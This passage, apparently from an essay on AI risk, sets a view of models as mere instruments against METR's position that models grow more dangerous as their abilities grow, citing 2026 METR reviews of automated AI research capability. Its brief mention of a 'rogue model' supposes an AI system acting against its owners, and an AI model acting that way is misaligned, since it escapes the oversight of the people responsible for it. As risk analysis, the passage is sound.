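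Someone who holds the instrument view would also call the risk of a rogue model low, but on the grounds that a model has no aims. They would see a more capable model as only a more powerful tool, and its owner as the source of the danger. METR, by contrast, holds that the model itself becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow, even if its owner and training methods stay the same.

Those abilities are growing quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to such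 research were becoming harder to measure. Evaluators who call a model safe because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous may therefore find it hard to tell when it becomes so.
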